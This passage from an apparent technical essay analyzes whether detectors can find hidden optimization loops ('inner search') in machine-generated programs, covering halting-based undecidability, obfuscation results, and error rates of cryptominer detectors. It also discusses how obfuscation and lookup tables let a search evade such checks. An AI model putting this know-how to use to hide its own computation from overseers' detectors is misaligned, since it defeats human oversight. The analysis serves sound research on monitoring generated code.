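4. No algorithm can determine this for every M, so the perfect detector can't exist.

The last step is Alan Turing's halting theorem. If a halting test existed, someone could write a program that applies the test to its own code, then runs forever if the answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "runs forever", so either answer would be wrong.

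M might run its own search, but `suspect` discards M's result, so the scores in that search don't determine what `suspect` returns. That search therefore doesn't count as an inner search.

The proof fails if "contains a search" is defined to include code that never runs, because `suspect` contains a hill climber whether or not it runs. But this definition also flags leftover code that has no effect on the answer, and it misses searches that aren't in the program's text, such as those that some AlphaEvolve programs requested from a language model and then executed.

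Another objection is that nobody would keep a program that might never return an answer. A small change removes this problem:

```python
def patient_suspect(n):
    if halts_within(M, n):       # simulate M for n steps
        return climb(n)
    return grid_points(n)        # a fixed layout
```

Suppose a program takes a number n and simulates another program, M, for n steps. If M halts within those steps, the program runs a hill climber with a time limit. Otherwise, it uses a fixed layout. The program always finishes, because both the simulation and the hill climber are limited. If M halts after 5,000 steps, the program searches whenever n is at least 5,000. If M never halts, it always uses the fixed layout. A detector that could tell, for every M, whether the program searches for at least one n would solve the halting problem, so undecidability also affects programs that always return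 an answer.

The proof shows that no algorithm can classify all programs, but it doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to classify. The eight test programs, for example, are easy to analyze one at a time. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), which applies Rice's theorem to traits such as moral behavior, includes a similar caution about particular functions.

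### Detectors that can answer "unknown"

A detector can avoid wrong answers by sometimes declining to answer, as termination provers do. For example, it could certify a program as search-free when it has a proof and answer "unknown" otherwise.

Such a tool must leave some search-free programs uncertified. Suppose it certified all of them. For any M, an analyst could then run M while applying the tool to `suspect`. If M halts, the analyst sees it halt. If M runs forever, `suspect` is search-free and the tool eventually certifies it. The analyst could therefore always find out whether M halts, which is impossible.

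Baldan and colleagues prove a stronger result for properties that their theorem covers. If a tool certifies programs that return zero for some input, and never certifies one wrongly, then every computable function has at least one program that computes it but that the tool does not certify. The lack of a certificate therefore gives no certain information about what a program computes.

Running a program has the opposite limitation. *Rice's theorem*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a method for finding out whether a function returns a value for at least one input. The method evaluates the function on more and more inputs in parallel. If the function returns a value for one of them, the method eventually finds it, but otherwise it may run forever. The same method would eventually expose a search in `patient_suspect` if M halts and the analyst can recognize a search in a trace,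 but it could never prove that the program contains no search.

### Programs with a time limit

The problem is decidable when both the running time and the set of possible inputs are limited. If `patient_suspect` accepts only n from 1 to 1,000, an analyst can run every case in under three hours, at about ten seconds each. Even fewer runs are needed when only the evaluator's own inputs matter. An AlphaEvolve program that has to produce one object for one fixed size has only that case to check, apart from differences in random seed and machine speed.

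A program can still have far too many cases to run. With 60 yes-or-no inputs, running every combination takes about 36,500 years at a million runs per second. A random seed is also an input, so it adds to the total.

Reading the code can sometimes replace these runs. If a program starts its search only when `n > 50`, an analyst can see this at once. But if the program starts the hill climber only when a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates outputs 1, a detector has to determine whether any input makes the circuit output 1 to know whether the program ever searches.

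This problem is circuit satisfiability. Chapman and Williams note that a computer can always solve it by checking the circuit's output for all 2ⁿ settings of its n inputs. But the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for all circuits would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems, and most researchers doubt that such methods exist. Perfect detection is therefore possible in principle when the program's running time is limited, but it may still take too long.

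However, NP-hardness concerns the worst case. SAT solvers can solve many large practical problems, and few programs are likely to hide a search behind a condition that is hard to satisfy, though an adversary might write one that does.

### A search and a table of its answers

A test that looks only at outputs fails for a simpler reason. Suppose someone fixes the seed of `place_points`, runs it for every n from 2 to 100, and saves the results in a table. The table holds 10,098 coordinates, or about 81 kilobytes at eight bytes each. A program that reads from this table returns the same points as the search.

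Even if the analyst uses earlier responses to choose later inputs, the two programs will always respond identically. A test based only on those responses must therefore give both programs the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them.

Fresh random numbers make a search harder to imitate with a table of stored answers. If a program stores 1,000 arrangements for one value of n and returns one at random, there is about an even chance that some arrangement will appear twice within 38 runs, whereas a random search will almost never repeat one. But a program that adds a little random noise to a fixed layout won't repeat itself either, so a lack of repeats doesn't prove that a program searches.

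Comparing a program's results on easy and difficult inputs also can't settle whether it contains a search. If good answers to the difficult inputs seem to need optimization, a program that does equally well on both may be searching, but it may also be using a lookup table that covers the difficult inputs. A program that does search might still do badly on them because it runs out of time.

The distribution of errors is another possible clue, because a program that returns the best of several guesses should make small errors more often than one that guesses once. If errors from single guesses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of ten guesses has an error above t with probability (1 − t)¹⁰, so most errors are close to zero.

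This clue can disappear completely. Suppose that a single guess has an exponentially distributed error, which exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ. For the best of ten independent guesses, the probability is

(e⁻ᵗ)¹⁰ = e⁻¹⁰ᵗ

This is also an exponential distribution, with a tenth of the average error, so from outputs alone the search looks just like a fixed rule that is ten times as accurate.

### Whether size and running time help

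Program size can rule out a lookup table. A packing program that accepts any list of 20 items, with sizes from 1 to 100, has 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ possible inputs, far too many to store. If a short program packs all such lists well, it must be calculating its answers. But it could still be using a short fixed rule, as `even_angles` does.

A short running time limits how many candidates a program could have scored, but a long one doesn't show that it searched, because a lookup table can wait before it answers. Suppose a processor carries out three billion instructions per second and scoring each candidate takes 30 instructions. A program that answers in one microsecond has time to score at most 100 candidates. The analyst has to measure from when the program loads and include any other processes it uses, because the program could otherwise search before the first question arrives or have another process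 do the search.

Unlike an ordinary test of outputs, replacing the objective can distinguish a search from a stored table. A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a program could detect the replacement and return a stored answer instead of searching.

An analyst can also read the code, but the Black-Box Hypothesis, which Chapman and Williams discuss, would limit what that reveals if it is true. It says that any semantic property of a circuit that can be determined efficiently by reading the circuit can also be determined efficiently just by running it. Nobody has proved or disproved this. Chapman and Williams show that a proof would settle a major open question, because it would imply that some NP problems have no efficient randomized algorithm. They prove versions of the hypothesis for much weaker analysts. In *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, Impagliazzo, Kabanets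 and colleagues (2017) conjecture that the hypothesis is false only if circuit satisfiability is easy.

The hypothesis covers only semantic properties, so static analysis could still be useful for finding search even if the hypothesis were proved. `place_points` and its table have the same outputs, but the code for `place_points` has a loop with 10,000 draws, while the table's code has a long list of numbers.

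### Why perfect disguise is impossible in general

Code is useful evidence only if nobody has disguised it too well. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is harder to analyze. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues studied the strongest form in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first presented in 2001). An ideal obfuscator would turn any program into a "virtual black box", meaning that anything an analyst could efficiently work out from the new code, they could also work out by running the original program. Reading the code would then add nothing to a test of outputs, and the problem of the search and its table would extend to every obfuscated program.

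Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can ensure, for all programs, that having the code reveals nothing more than running the program would. For example, suppose program A returns a secret word if its input is a certain secret number, and returns 0 otherwise. Program B takes another program's code, runs it on the secret number and reports whether it returns the secret word. Anyone who has A's code, however scrambled, can give it to B and get a yes. Someone who can only run the two programs has no code to give to B, and A looks like a program that always returns 0 unless they guess the secret number.

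Barak and colleagues constructed a family of programs with an extreme version of this weakness. An analyst who has any efficient program that computes the same function can recover the original source code in time roughly proportional to the square of that program's running time. No efficient method that only runs the program can determine even one particular bit of the source. The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time, and a version of it covers obfuscators that preserve the program's outputs only approximately.

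Barak and colleagues showed that no method can hide everything about every program. Their counterexample, which they call "somewhat contrived", leaves open whether an obfuscator could hide a particular hill climber, so their result doesn't guarantee that analysts can detect every hidden search.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and return the same output for every input, no efficient method should be able to tell which one an obfuscated version came from with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

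*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to build such an obfuscator for circuits. Earlier constructions relied on new assumptions, several of which other researchers broke. Their construction uses four older assumptions. Two are that systems of linear equations containing random errors are hard to solve. Another is that very simple circuits can stretch a short random string into a longer one that still looks random. The last concerns hidden exponents in certain algebraic groups. All four remain unproven, so the guarantee is conditional.

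The argument against a general detector has four steps:

1. Take a program that searches and a search-free twin with the same size and the same outputs.
2. Obfuscate both.
3. Apply any efficient detector to the results. If it flags one kind noticeably more often than the other, it can tell them apart, which contradicts the guarantee.
4. Any efficient detector must therefore flag both kinds at almost the same rate.

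If a detector flags 90% of the obfuscated searches, it must also flag about 90% of the obfuscated twins. In a collection with equal numbers of each, its precision is about 0.5, no better than guessing. Dynamic analysis doesn't help, because the guarantee covers every efficient method, including those that run the code and record each step.

It is less clear that the detector has made a mistake, because the obfuscated program may no longer search. Barak and colleagues describe a very slow indistinguishability obfuscator that lists all circuits of the original's size in a fixed order and returns the first one that computes the same function. A search and its twin would become the same circuit. If that circuit contains no search, a detector is right to pass it in both cases, even though it can't tell which program the circuit came from. An efficient obfuscator needn't produce identical circuits,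 but it may be equally unclear whether its output still contains a search.

### Do the obfuscation premises hold?

The argument requires an equivalent program that doesn't search. For `place_points` with a fixed seed and n at most 100, a lookup table of about 650,000 bits is enough. A circuit for the full search would be much larger, because it has to compare up to 4,950 pairs of points in each of 10,000 draws. Someone could therefore add unused parts to the table until the sizes match. If the seed is a 64-bit input, however, the table would need 2⁶⁴ entries for each n. A short formula might replace the table for some problems, but others may have no search-free solution of reasonable size.

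Without a twin, the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation doesn't guarantee that the search is hidden from a detector, but detection may still be impossible. Barak and colleagues proved that, after suitable padding, an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator hides the differences between two programs about as well as any other obfuscator whose output length depends only on the input program's length. If any such obfuscator could hide a search, an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator could too, given that padding.

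When a twin exists, failing to detect the search may matter little. Hubinger's worry that a search might act differently from heuristics in new situations doesn't apply, because twins agree on every input. If the search returns a harmful answer, so does its twin, and an analyst would need to test for the harm rather than for search. A mathematician who wants an explicit construction couldn't learn much from either obfuscated program.

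The amount of computation obfuscation requires is a more immediate obstacle. The definition requires only that the obfuscator run in polynomial time, which can still be enormous. If the running time grew like the fifth power of the circuit's size, obfuscating a circuit with 1,000 gates would take 10¹⁵ steps, and a search with millions of steps needs a far larger circuit. Known constructions are far too slow for everyday programs. An outer loop is also unlikely to obfuscate a program this way by accident, especially if it favors short programs and discards slow ones.

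An inspector can also refuse code that nobody can read. The guarantee prevents a detector from telling the two obfuscated programs apart, but not from recognizing that both are obfuscated. Rejecting both keeps out the disguised search. It also rejects the harmless program, but its author can submit the original code instead.

This policy is harder to apply to code that is merely confusing. Barak and colleagues joke that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs". Evolved programs can be hard to read even when nobody has tried to disguise them, and a strict inspector would reject many of them too.

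### What remains possible

These results rule out a detector, static or dynamic, that is right about every program. They don't set a minimum error rate for the programs that an outer loop normally produces. A detector could be right about all 5,000 programs from one run and still fail on `suspect`.

Guarantees are also possible for restricted code. A user could accept only short programs without loops, recursion or outside calls, and reject any program the detector marks "unknown". The number of operations in such a program limits how many candidates it can score. This rule would reject many useful programs, and relying on a less strict one would require evidence of how often the detector is right on real code.

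## Error rates on obfuscated and unfamiliar code

A detector can miss a search because the program became messy as it evolved, because it searches in a way the detector's author didn't foresee, or because someone disguised it. The closest measurements come mainly from studies of how generated code changes during a run and from tests of detectors on disguised cryptocurrency miners.

### Code that grows as it evolves

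*Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025) measures how generated code changes during a run. The programs came from LLaMEA, from a version of LLaMEA that also tunes each program's parameters, and from Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), which evolves smaller functions. The tasks were numerical optimization, online bin packing and the traveling salesperson problem.

They measured the size, depth and branching of each program's syntax tree, along with graph measures such as the greatest distance between two nodes. They also counted the program's parameters, its tokens (the words and symbols in the code) and the independent paths through it (its cyclomatic complexity).

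The LLaMEA systems tended to produce programs with more tokens as a run went on, especially when using GPT-4o. More complex code tended to score higher in numerical optimization and bin packing but lower on the traveling salesperson problem.

Growth of this kind is mainly a problem for static analysis, because traces are much less affected by the length of the code. With the 70% chance per call assumed earlier, a tool finds all of a five-link chain about 17% of the time, so adding two helper functions to a three-link chain between a loop and its score could roughly halve the chance of connecting them. This is an illustration, since van Stein and colleagues didn't measure chains of calls.

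The syntax-tree features would make a poor search detector by themselves. The random search `place_points` and the log reader `hottest` each have one loop with one `if` inside it, so both have a cyclomatic complexity of 3. Changing `range(10_000)` to `range(1)` in `place_points` makes it return its first random draw without changing the shape of the tree. Van Stein and colleagues acknowledge that a badly configured algorithm has exactly the same tree features as a well-tuned version.

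### Detectors trained on one model's programs

Language models also differ in coding style. In the numerical optimization task, van Stein and colleagues plotted each program in two dimensions based on its features. Programs written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o occupied different regions. Separate LLaMEA runs mostly didn't overlap either.

A detector trained on such programs could learn to recognize the author instead of the search. Suppose a training set holds 100 searches written by one model and 100 fixed rules written by another. A classifier that has learned only to tell the two styles apart will score perfectly on new programs as long as the first model writes only searches and the second only fixed rules. But it will wrongly flag a fixed rule written by the first model and miss a search written by the second.

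The usual random split into training and test sets would hide this fault, because both sets would contain programs by the same models and from the same runs. In LLaMEA's default setting, each new program is an altered version of a single parent, so the test set would include close relatives of programs in the training set. Keeping all of one model's programs out of training and then testing on them gives a more realistic estimate of the error rate. The analyst can also hold out whole runs, or train on early generations and test on late ones.

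The evidence for distinct styles comes from a kind of map that can exaggerate the gaps between groups. It does not include a measured success rate at identifying which model wrote a program. The three models are also old, and newer ones may have more similar styles or more distinct ones. Either way, an error rate measured on one model's programs is weak evidence of the error rate on another's.

### Old searches under new names

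An unfamiliar search may be less of a problem if it is a familiar one with a new name. Researchers have published many metaheuristics, often named after animals or natural processes, and *BMR and BWR* (2024) cites a review that covered about 540 of them. A detector with a separate pattern for each would be impractical to maintain.

Critics argue that many of these algorithms contain little that is new. According to *Salp Swarm Optimization* (2021), Weyland proved that harmony search is a special case of evolution strategies, a much older family. The same paper reports that Camacho-Villalón and colleagues found that cuckoo search met none of their four criteria, which included novelty and usefulness. Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo reached a similar verdict on the grey wolf, firefly and bat algorithms in a 2020 paper cited by *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics*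 (2024). *Mitigating Metaphors* (2019) finds that all the recent nature-inspired algorithms it reviews combine hill climbing, a memory of earlier results and a population of candidates.

The firefly algorithm shows how such an argument works. Fister, Hozjan and colleagues (2026), in *Framework for identifying the equivalence between Nature-Inspired Metaheuristics*, give its rule for moving a candidate xᵢ toward a better candidate xⱼ at distance r:

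new xᵢ = xᵢ + β₀·e^(−γr²)·(xⱼ − xᵢ) + α·(random − ½)

The reduction takes three steps:

1. Set γ to zero. The exponential becomes 1, so the strength of the attraction no longer depends on distance and is a constant, β.
2. Move every candidate toward the best one found so far, x\*, instead of toward each better neighbor.
3. Collect the terms in xᵢ. The rule becomes (1 − β)·xᵢ + β·x\* + α·(random − ½).

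This is the update rule of accelerated particle swarm optimization, which has a different metaphor (a flock of birds looking for food).

Fister and colleagues accept the algebra but object that most such critiques don't show how the algorithms behave when they run, so they propose a test of behavior. One algorithm runs and records its candidates and scores. A second starts from the same population, and an optimizer adjusts its parameters to match that record as closely as possible. The two count as equivalent if their records differ by less than 1% on a standard similarity measure. In experiments on the sum-of-squares function, high similarity was hard or impossible to reach with limited computing. However, the 1% threshold is strict, and failing to find matching parameters doesn't prove that none exist.

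Both sides may be right, because two algorithms can share a structure and still produce different traces. This is a reason for a detector to rely on general evidence, such as whether scores influence later candidates, rather than on a trace profile learned from one algorithm.

General evidence can still miss an unfamiliar search. The central step of the firefly algorithm might look like this in Python:

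```python
if brightness(flies[j]) > brightness(flies[i]):
    flies[i] = move_toward(flies[i], flies[j])
```

The comparison controls the update, but the program stores a new position that it hasn't scored yet, so the four-step detector rejects these lines, as it does Newton's method. It would normally still flag the program, because the standard version also records the brightest firefly. It would miss a variant that returned the average position of the final swarm. The rerun with shuffled scores should catch that variant, since different scores would send the fireflies to different places.

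These critiques also concern algorithms that people designed and published. Evolved programs may not stay within the same families, and a narrow pattern can miss even a familiar algorithm. The binary-search pattern, for example, missed most real implementations.

### Signatures for families of algorithms

Security researchers have faced the same problem with cryptographic code. *Automated detection and classification of cryptographic algorithms in binary programs* (2015) describes an early detector that compared a program's instruction sequences and constants with those from known implementations. Such a tool can't recognize a cipher that a company designed for its own products.

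*Where's Crypto?* (Meijer, Moonsamy and Wetzels, 2020) extended detection to proprietary ciphers. Earlier work had looked for the data-flow graphs of particular known algorithms. Meijer and colleagues wrote signatures for whole classes of algorithm and combined graph matching with symbolic execution, which runs code on symbols instead of actual numbers. They tested the signatures on public and proprietary programs.

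A search detector could similarly have separate signatures for local search, population methods and gradient descent. It would still miss any algorithm outside these classes. Searches also probably divide less clearly into classes than ciphers do, because cipher designers tend to reuse a few building blocks, while an evolved program can mix a fixed layout, a solver and its own annealing in one function.

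### Cryptocurrency miners before and after obfuscation

Cryptocurrency mining is the closest measured case of deliberately disguised search. A Bitcoin miner combines a block of transactions with a trial number, computes a hash (a scrambled, fixed-length number), and repeats with new trial numbers until a hash falls below a target. The trial numbers are candidates and the hashes are their scores, so a miner is a random search that stops at its first success. Some websites secretly run miners in visitors' browsers, and the people who write these miners have good reason to hide the code.

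Sermchaiwong (2025), in *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining*, tested several detectors on six open-source miners, 30 versions of them obfuscated with publicly available tools, and 29 harmless web applications. Three of the detectors are static. MINOS turns the program file into a grayscale image and classifies it with a neural network. Minesweeper counts instructions that are typical of cryptography. WASim applies one of four machine-learning models to features such as function sizes.

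Sermchaiwong's own detector, PoT, works at run time:

1. It records how data flows through three kinds of instruction that are common in hash functions.
2. It merges repeated parts of the resulting graph. For one miner, this reduces 1,326 nodes to 8.
3. It takes 500 random fragments from the graph of a known miner and looks for each in the graph of the program under test.
4. It flags the program if at least 65% of the fragments from any known miner are present.

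The counts below come from the published results for each program.

| Detector | Plain miners found (of 6) | Obfuscated miners found (of 30) | Harmless programs flagged (of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINOS | 6 | 16 | 5 |
| Minesweeper | 6 | 28 | 28 |
| WASim, naive Bayes | 3 | 17 | 19 |
| WASim, random forest | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| WASim, neural network | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| WASim, support vector machine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
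| PoT (run time) | 6 | 29 | 0 |

The effect of obfuscation is clearest in MINOS, whose recall fell from 100% to 53%. Minesweeper flags nearly everything, which is the only reason it seems to resist obfuscation. A high detection rate on obfuscated code is therefore little evidence of accuracy unless the false-alarm rate is also known.

PoT's result supports the general case for dynamic analysis. Researchers regard dynamic classifiers as more precise than static ones but have largely dismissed them as too slow, according to da Silva, Castrillon and Pereira in *A Comparative Study on the Accuracy and the Speed*.

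PoT may not do as well on other programs. The 30 obfuscated programs come from only six originals, and the 65% threshold may have been set using the same samples. One harmless program, which computes factorials, scored 63.9%, just below the threshold.

A more serious gap is that Sermchaiwong obfuscated only miners. One kind of obfuscation made programs resemble every miner in the database, apparently because it produced complex graphs. One obfuscated miner contained only 31% of its original's fragments, but PoT flagged it because it contained 80% of a different miner's. Some of PoT's success may therefore come from detecting the effects of obfuscation, and it might also flag a harmless program obfuscated with the same tools.

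### Unfamiliar miners

PoT compared each obfuscated miner with a database that already held the original. The published scores also give a rough estimate of how it would do on an unfamiliar miner. If each plain miner's own entry is removed from the database and the threshold stays at 65%, PoT would miss three of the six. Two of the other three run the same algorithm and match each other. Only the Ethereum miner matches miners that use other algorithms, and Sermchaiwong suggests that the large size of its graph is the reason.

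This result is calculated from the scores rather than from an experiment Sermchaiwong ran, and six miners is a very small sample. But it suggests that PoT performs much better on a disguised version of a known miner than on an undisguised miner of an unknown kind. Generated programs vary widely and are probably rarely disguised, so the result for unknown kinds may be more relevant to them.

### Where the mining analogy fails

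Miners are unusually easy to recognize as search. Most browser miners come from a few services and use a few hash functions, so a small database can cover them. A miner's developer also can't replace the hash function, because the currency's rules specify it. An outer loop, by contrast, can replace a hill climber with a genetic algorithm or create a new scoring function, as long as the result scores well under the evaluator.

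PoT also tracks only three bitwise integer operations, which hash functions use heavily. A program that arranges circles or points mostly does floating-point arithmetic, so PoT would record little of its search.

One of the 29 harmless programs demonstrates the path-finding algorithm A\*, which chooses between possible routes by their estimated lengths. PoT correctly doesn't flag it as a miner, but if PoT were used to detect inner search in general, not flagging this program would be an error.

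Detectors of cryptographic routines have a similar advantage. *FoC* (2024), which uses language models to identify cryptographic functions in compiled programs, sets obfuscated programs aside as a separate problem. It describes two earlier tools for them, Aligot and CryptoHunt, which rely on the relationship between a loop's inputs and outputs. This works well for a standard cipher because every correct implementation gives the same output for the same input, however obfuscated the code, but a hill climber has no standard output to compare against. Even for ciphers, *FoC* says that these methods take a lot of manual work and may struggle with new kinds of obfuscation.

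### Undoing the disguise

An alternative is to simplify the code before looking for a search in it. In *Augmenting Search-based Program Synthesis with Local Inference Rules to Improve Black-box Deobfuscation*, Attias, Bellec and colleagues present XSmir, a tool that does this for short fragments. It runs a fragment on sample inputs and looks for a simple expression that gives the same outputs, ignoring how the fragment is written.

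XSmir is itself a local search. It makes a random change to its current expression and keeps the change if the outputs move closer to the recorded ones. After too many failures in a row, it accepts any change in order to escape a dead end. At each step it also checks whether a simple correction, such as adding a constant, would make the outputs match.

Attias and colleagues report that XSmir recovered 76% of the expressions in their obfuscated test code, compared with 63% for the earlier approach. One expression from the Snapchat app had 306 parts but was equivalent to multiplying a number by 1,000. XSmir found this in 5 milliseconds, while two earlier tools failed after an hour because they had to build every constant from the number 1.

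For a search detector, the recovery rate for single expressions matters less than the rate for recovering every expression it needs. If it needs three expressions to connect a candidate, its score and the comparison, and each is recovered 76% of the time with independent failures, it recovers all three about 44% of the time. Many scores are also too complicated for this method. For example, the function `smallest_gap` compares every pair of points, which takes far more than one short expression.

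Attias and colleagues don't claim to recover whole programs, which they consider likely infeasible. They expect a skilled analyst to choose the fragment and interpret the result. The recovered expression can match the sampled inputs and still be wrong on others.

Language models may make this work easier. Elastic, a security company, writes that these models can now break program obfuscation, but that is a vendor's claim rather than a measured success rate. The earlier renaming experiment doesn't test this claim, because renaming leaves a program's structure intact.

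An analyst can also test for obfuscation itself. *An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store* (2025) describes classifiers that estimate whether an Android app is obfuscated, which tool was used and which techniques it applied. These classifiers are limited because no training data exist for unknown tools. Obfuscation is also poor evidence of a hidden search in ordinary software, because companies use it to protect their code from copying. Attias and colleagues cite a figure of 50% for the share of the most popular apps in Google's store that are obfuscated. Obfuscation would be more suspicious in a program produced by an outer loop, because the need to protect trade secrets would not explain it.

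### How the share of searches changes the errors

A detector with fixed error rates can be reliable on one collection and unreliable on another. Suppose that it finds 90% of programs that search and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. If p is the share of programs that search, its precision is

0.90p / (0.90p + 0.05(1 − p))

For 1,000 programs, the formula gives these results:

| | 5% of programs search | 90% of programs search |
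|---|---|---|
| Searches flagged | 45 | 810 |
| Other programs flagged | 47.5 | 5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 49% | 99.4% |
| Searches not flagged | 5 | 90 |
| Other programs not flagged | 902.5 | 95 |
| Share of passes that are right | 99.4% | 51% |

When few programs search, about half of the detector's flags are false alarms, so each flagged program needs to be checked again. When most programs search, as they may in AlphaEvolve's search mode, the flags are almost always right, but for a user who wants search-free code, nearly half of the programs that the detector passes would still contain a search.

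Published precision figures can't be applied to a new collection of programs. Sermchaiwong reports a precision of 81.5% for MINOS, but more than half of the test programs were miners. If only 5% were miners and the error rates on obfuscated miners and harmless programs stayed the same, about 14% of the programs MINOS flagged would be miners.

Small tests are also misleading when false alarms are rare. PoT flagged none of 29 harmless programs, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would do the same about 5% of the time. If PoT's true rate were that high, only about a third of its flags would be correct in a collection where 5% of the programs are miners. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 1%, an analyst would have to test about 300 harmless programs and get no false alarms.

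### Combining detectors

Using two detectors helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. The table below assumes two detectors, each with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, and a collection in which 5% of programs perform search.

| A program counts as flagged if | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector flags it | 90% | 5% | 49% |
| Either flags it, errors independent | 99% | 9.75% | 35% |
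| Both flag it, errors independent | 81% | 0.25% | 94% |
| Either or both flag it, errors identical | 90% | 5% | 49% |

If two detectors make independent errors, an analyst can combine them to trade false alarms against missed searches. An analyst who must not miss a search can accept a flag from either detector, while one with little time to review flags can require both. If the detectors fail on the same programs, the second adds no information but makes the result seem confirmed.

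In the mining data, the detectors' errors overlap strongly. MINOS misses 14 of the 30 obfuscated miners, WASim's random forest misses 20, and its neural network misses 26. If these errors were independent, about 8 miners would escape all three detectors. The actual number is 12, so adding both WASim models to MINOS raises the number of miners found only from 16 to 18, while the number of harmless programs flagged rises from 5 to 7.

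The overlap is expected, because all three classify the file without running it. MINOS and PoT analyze different things and complement each other better. PoT finds a miner that all six static detectors miss, and MINOS finds the only one that PoT misses. Together they find all 30 miners, but MINOS still raises five false alarms.

The checks for inner search also share blind spots. Scanning for library names and logging library calls both depend on the same list of known optimizers, so neither finds a hill climber written from scratch. The four-step detector and a syntax-tree pattern for best-so-far updates both need a comparison of scores, which handwritten gradient descent doesn't have.

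At run time, the record count, the shuffled rerun and the objective replacement all depend on the analyst choosing the right objective-like function. If the analyst wraps the wrong one, all three can wrongly indicate that the program doesn't search. They also use the same test inputs, so all three miss any search those inputs don't trigger.

A better pairing would combine checks with different requirements, such as the four-step detector, which doesn't need the search to run, and the shuffled rerun, which doesn't need readable code. An analyst can estimate how much the two checks' errors overlap by applying both to programs that people have already classified and counting the searches that both miss.

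That estimate can go out of date, because selecting programs against a detector can favor the ones it misses.
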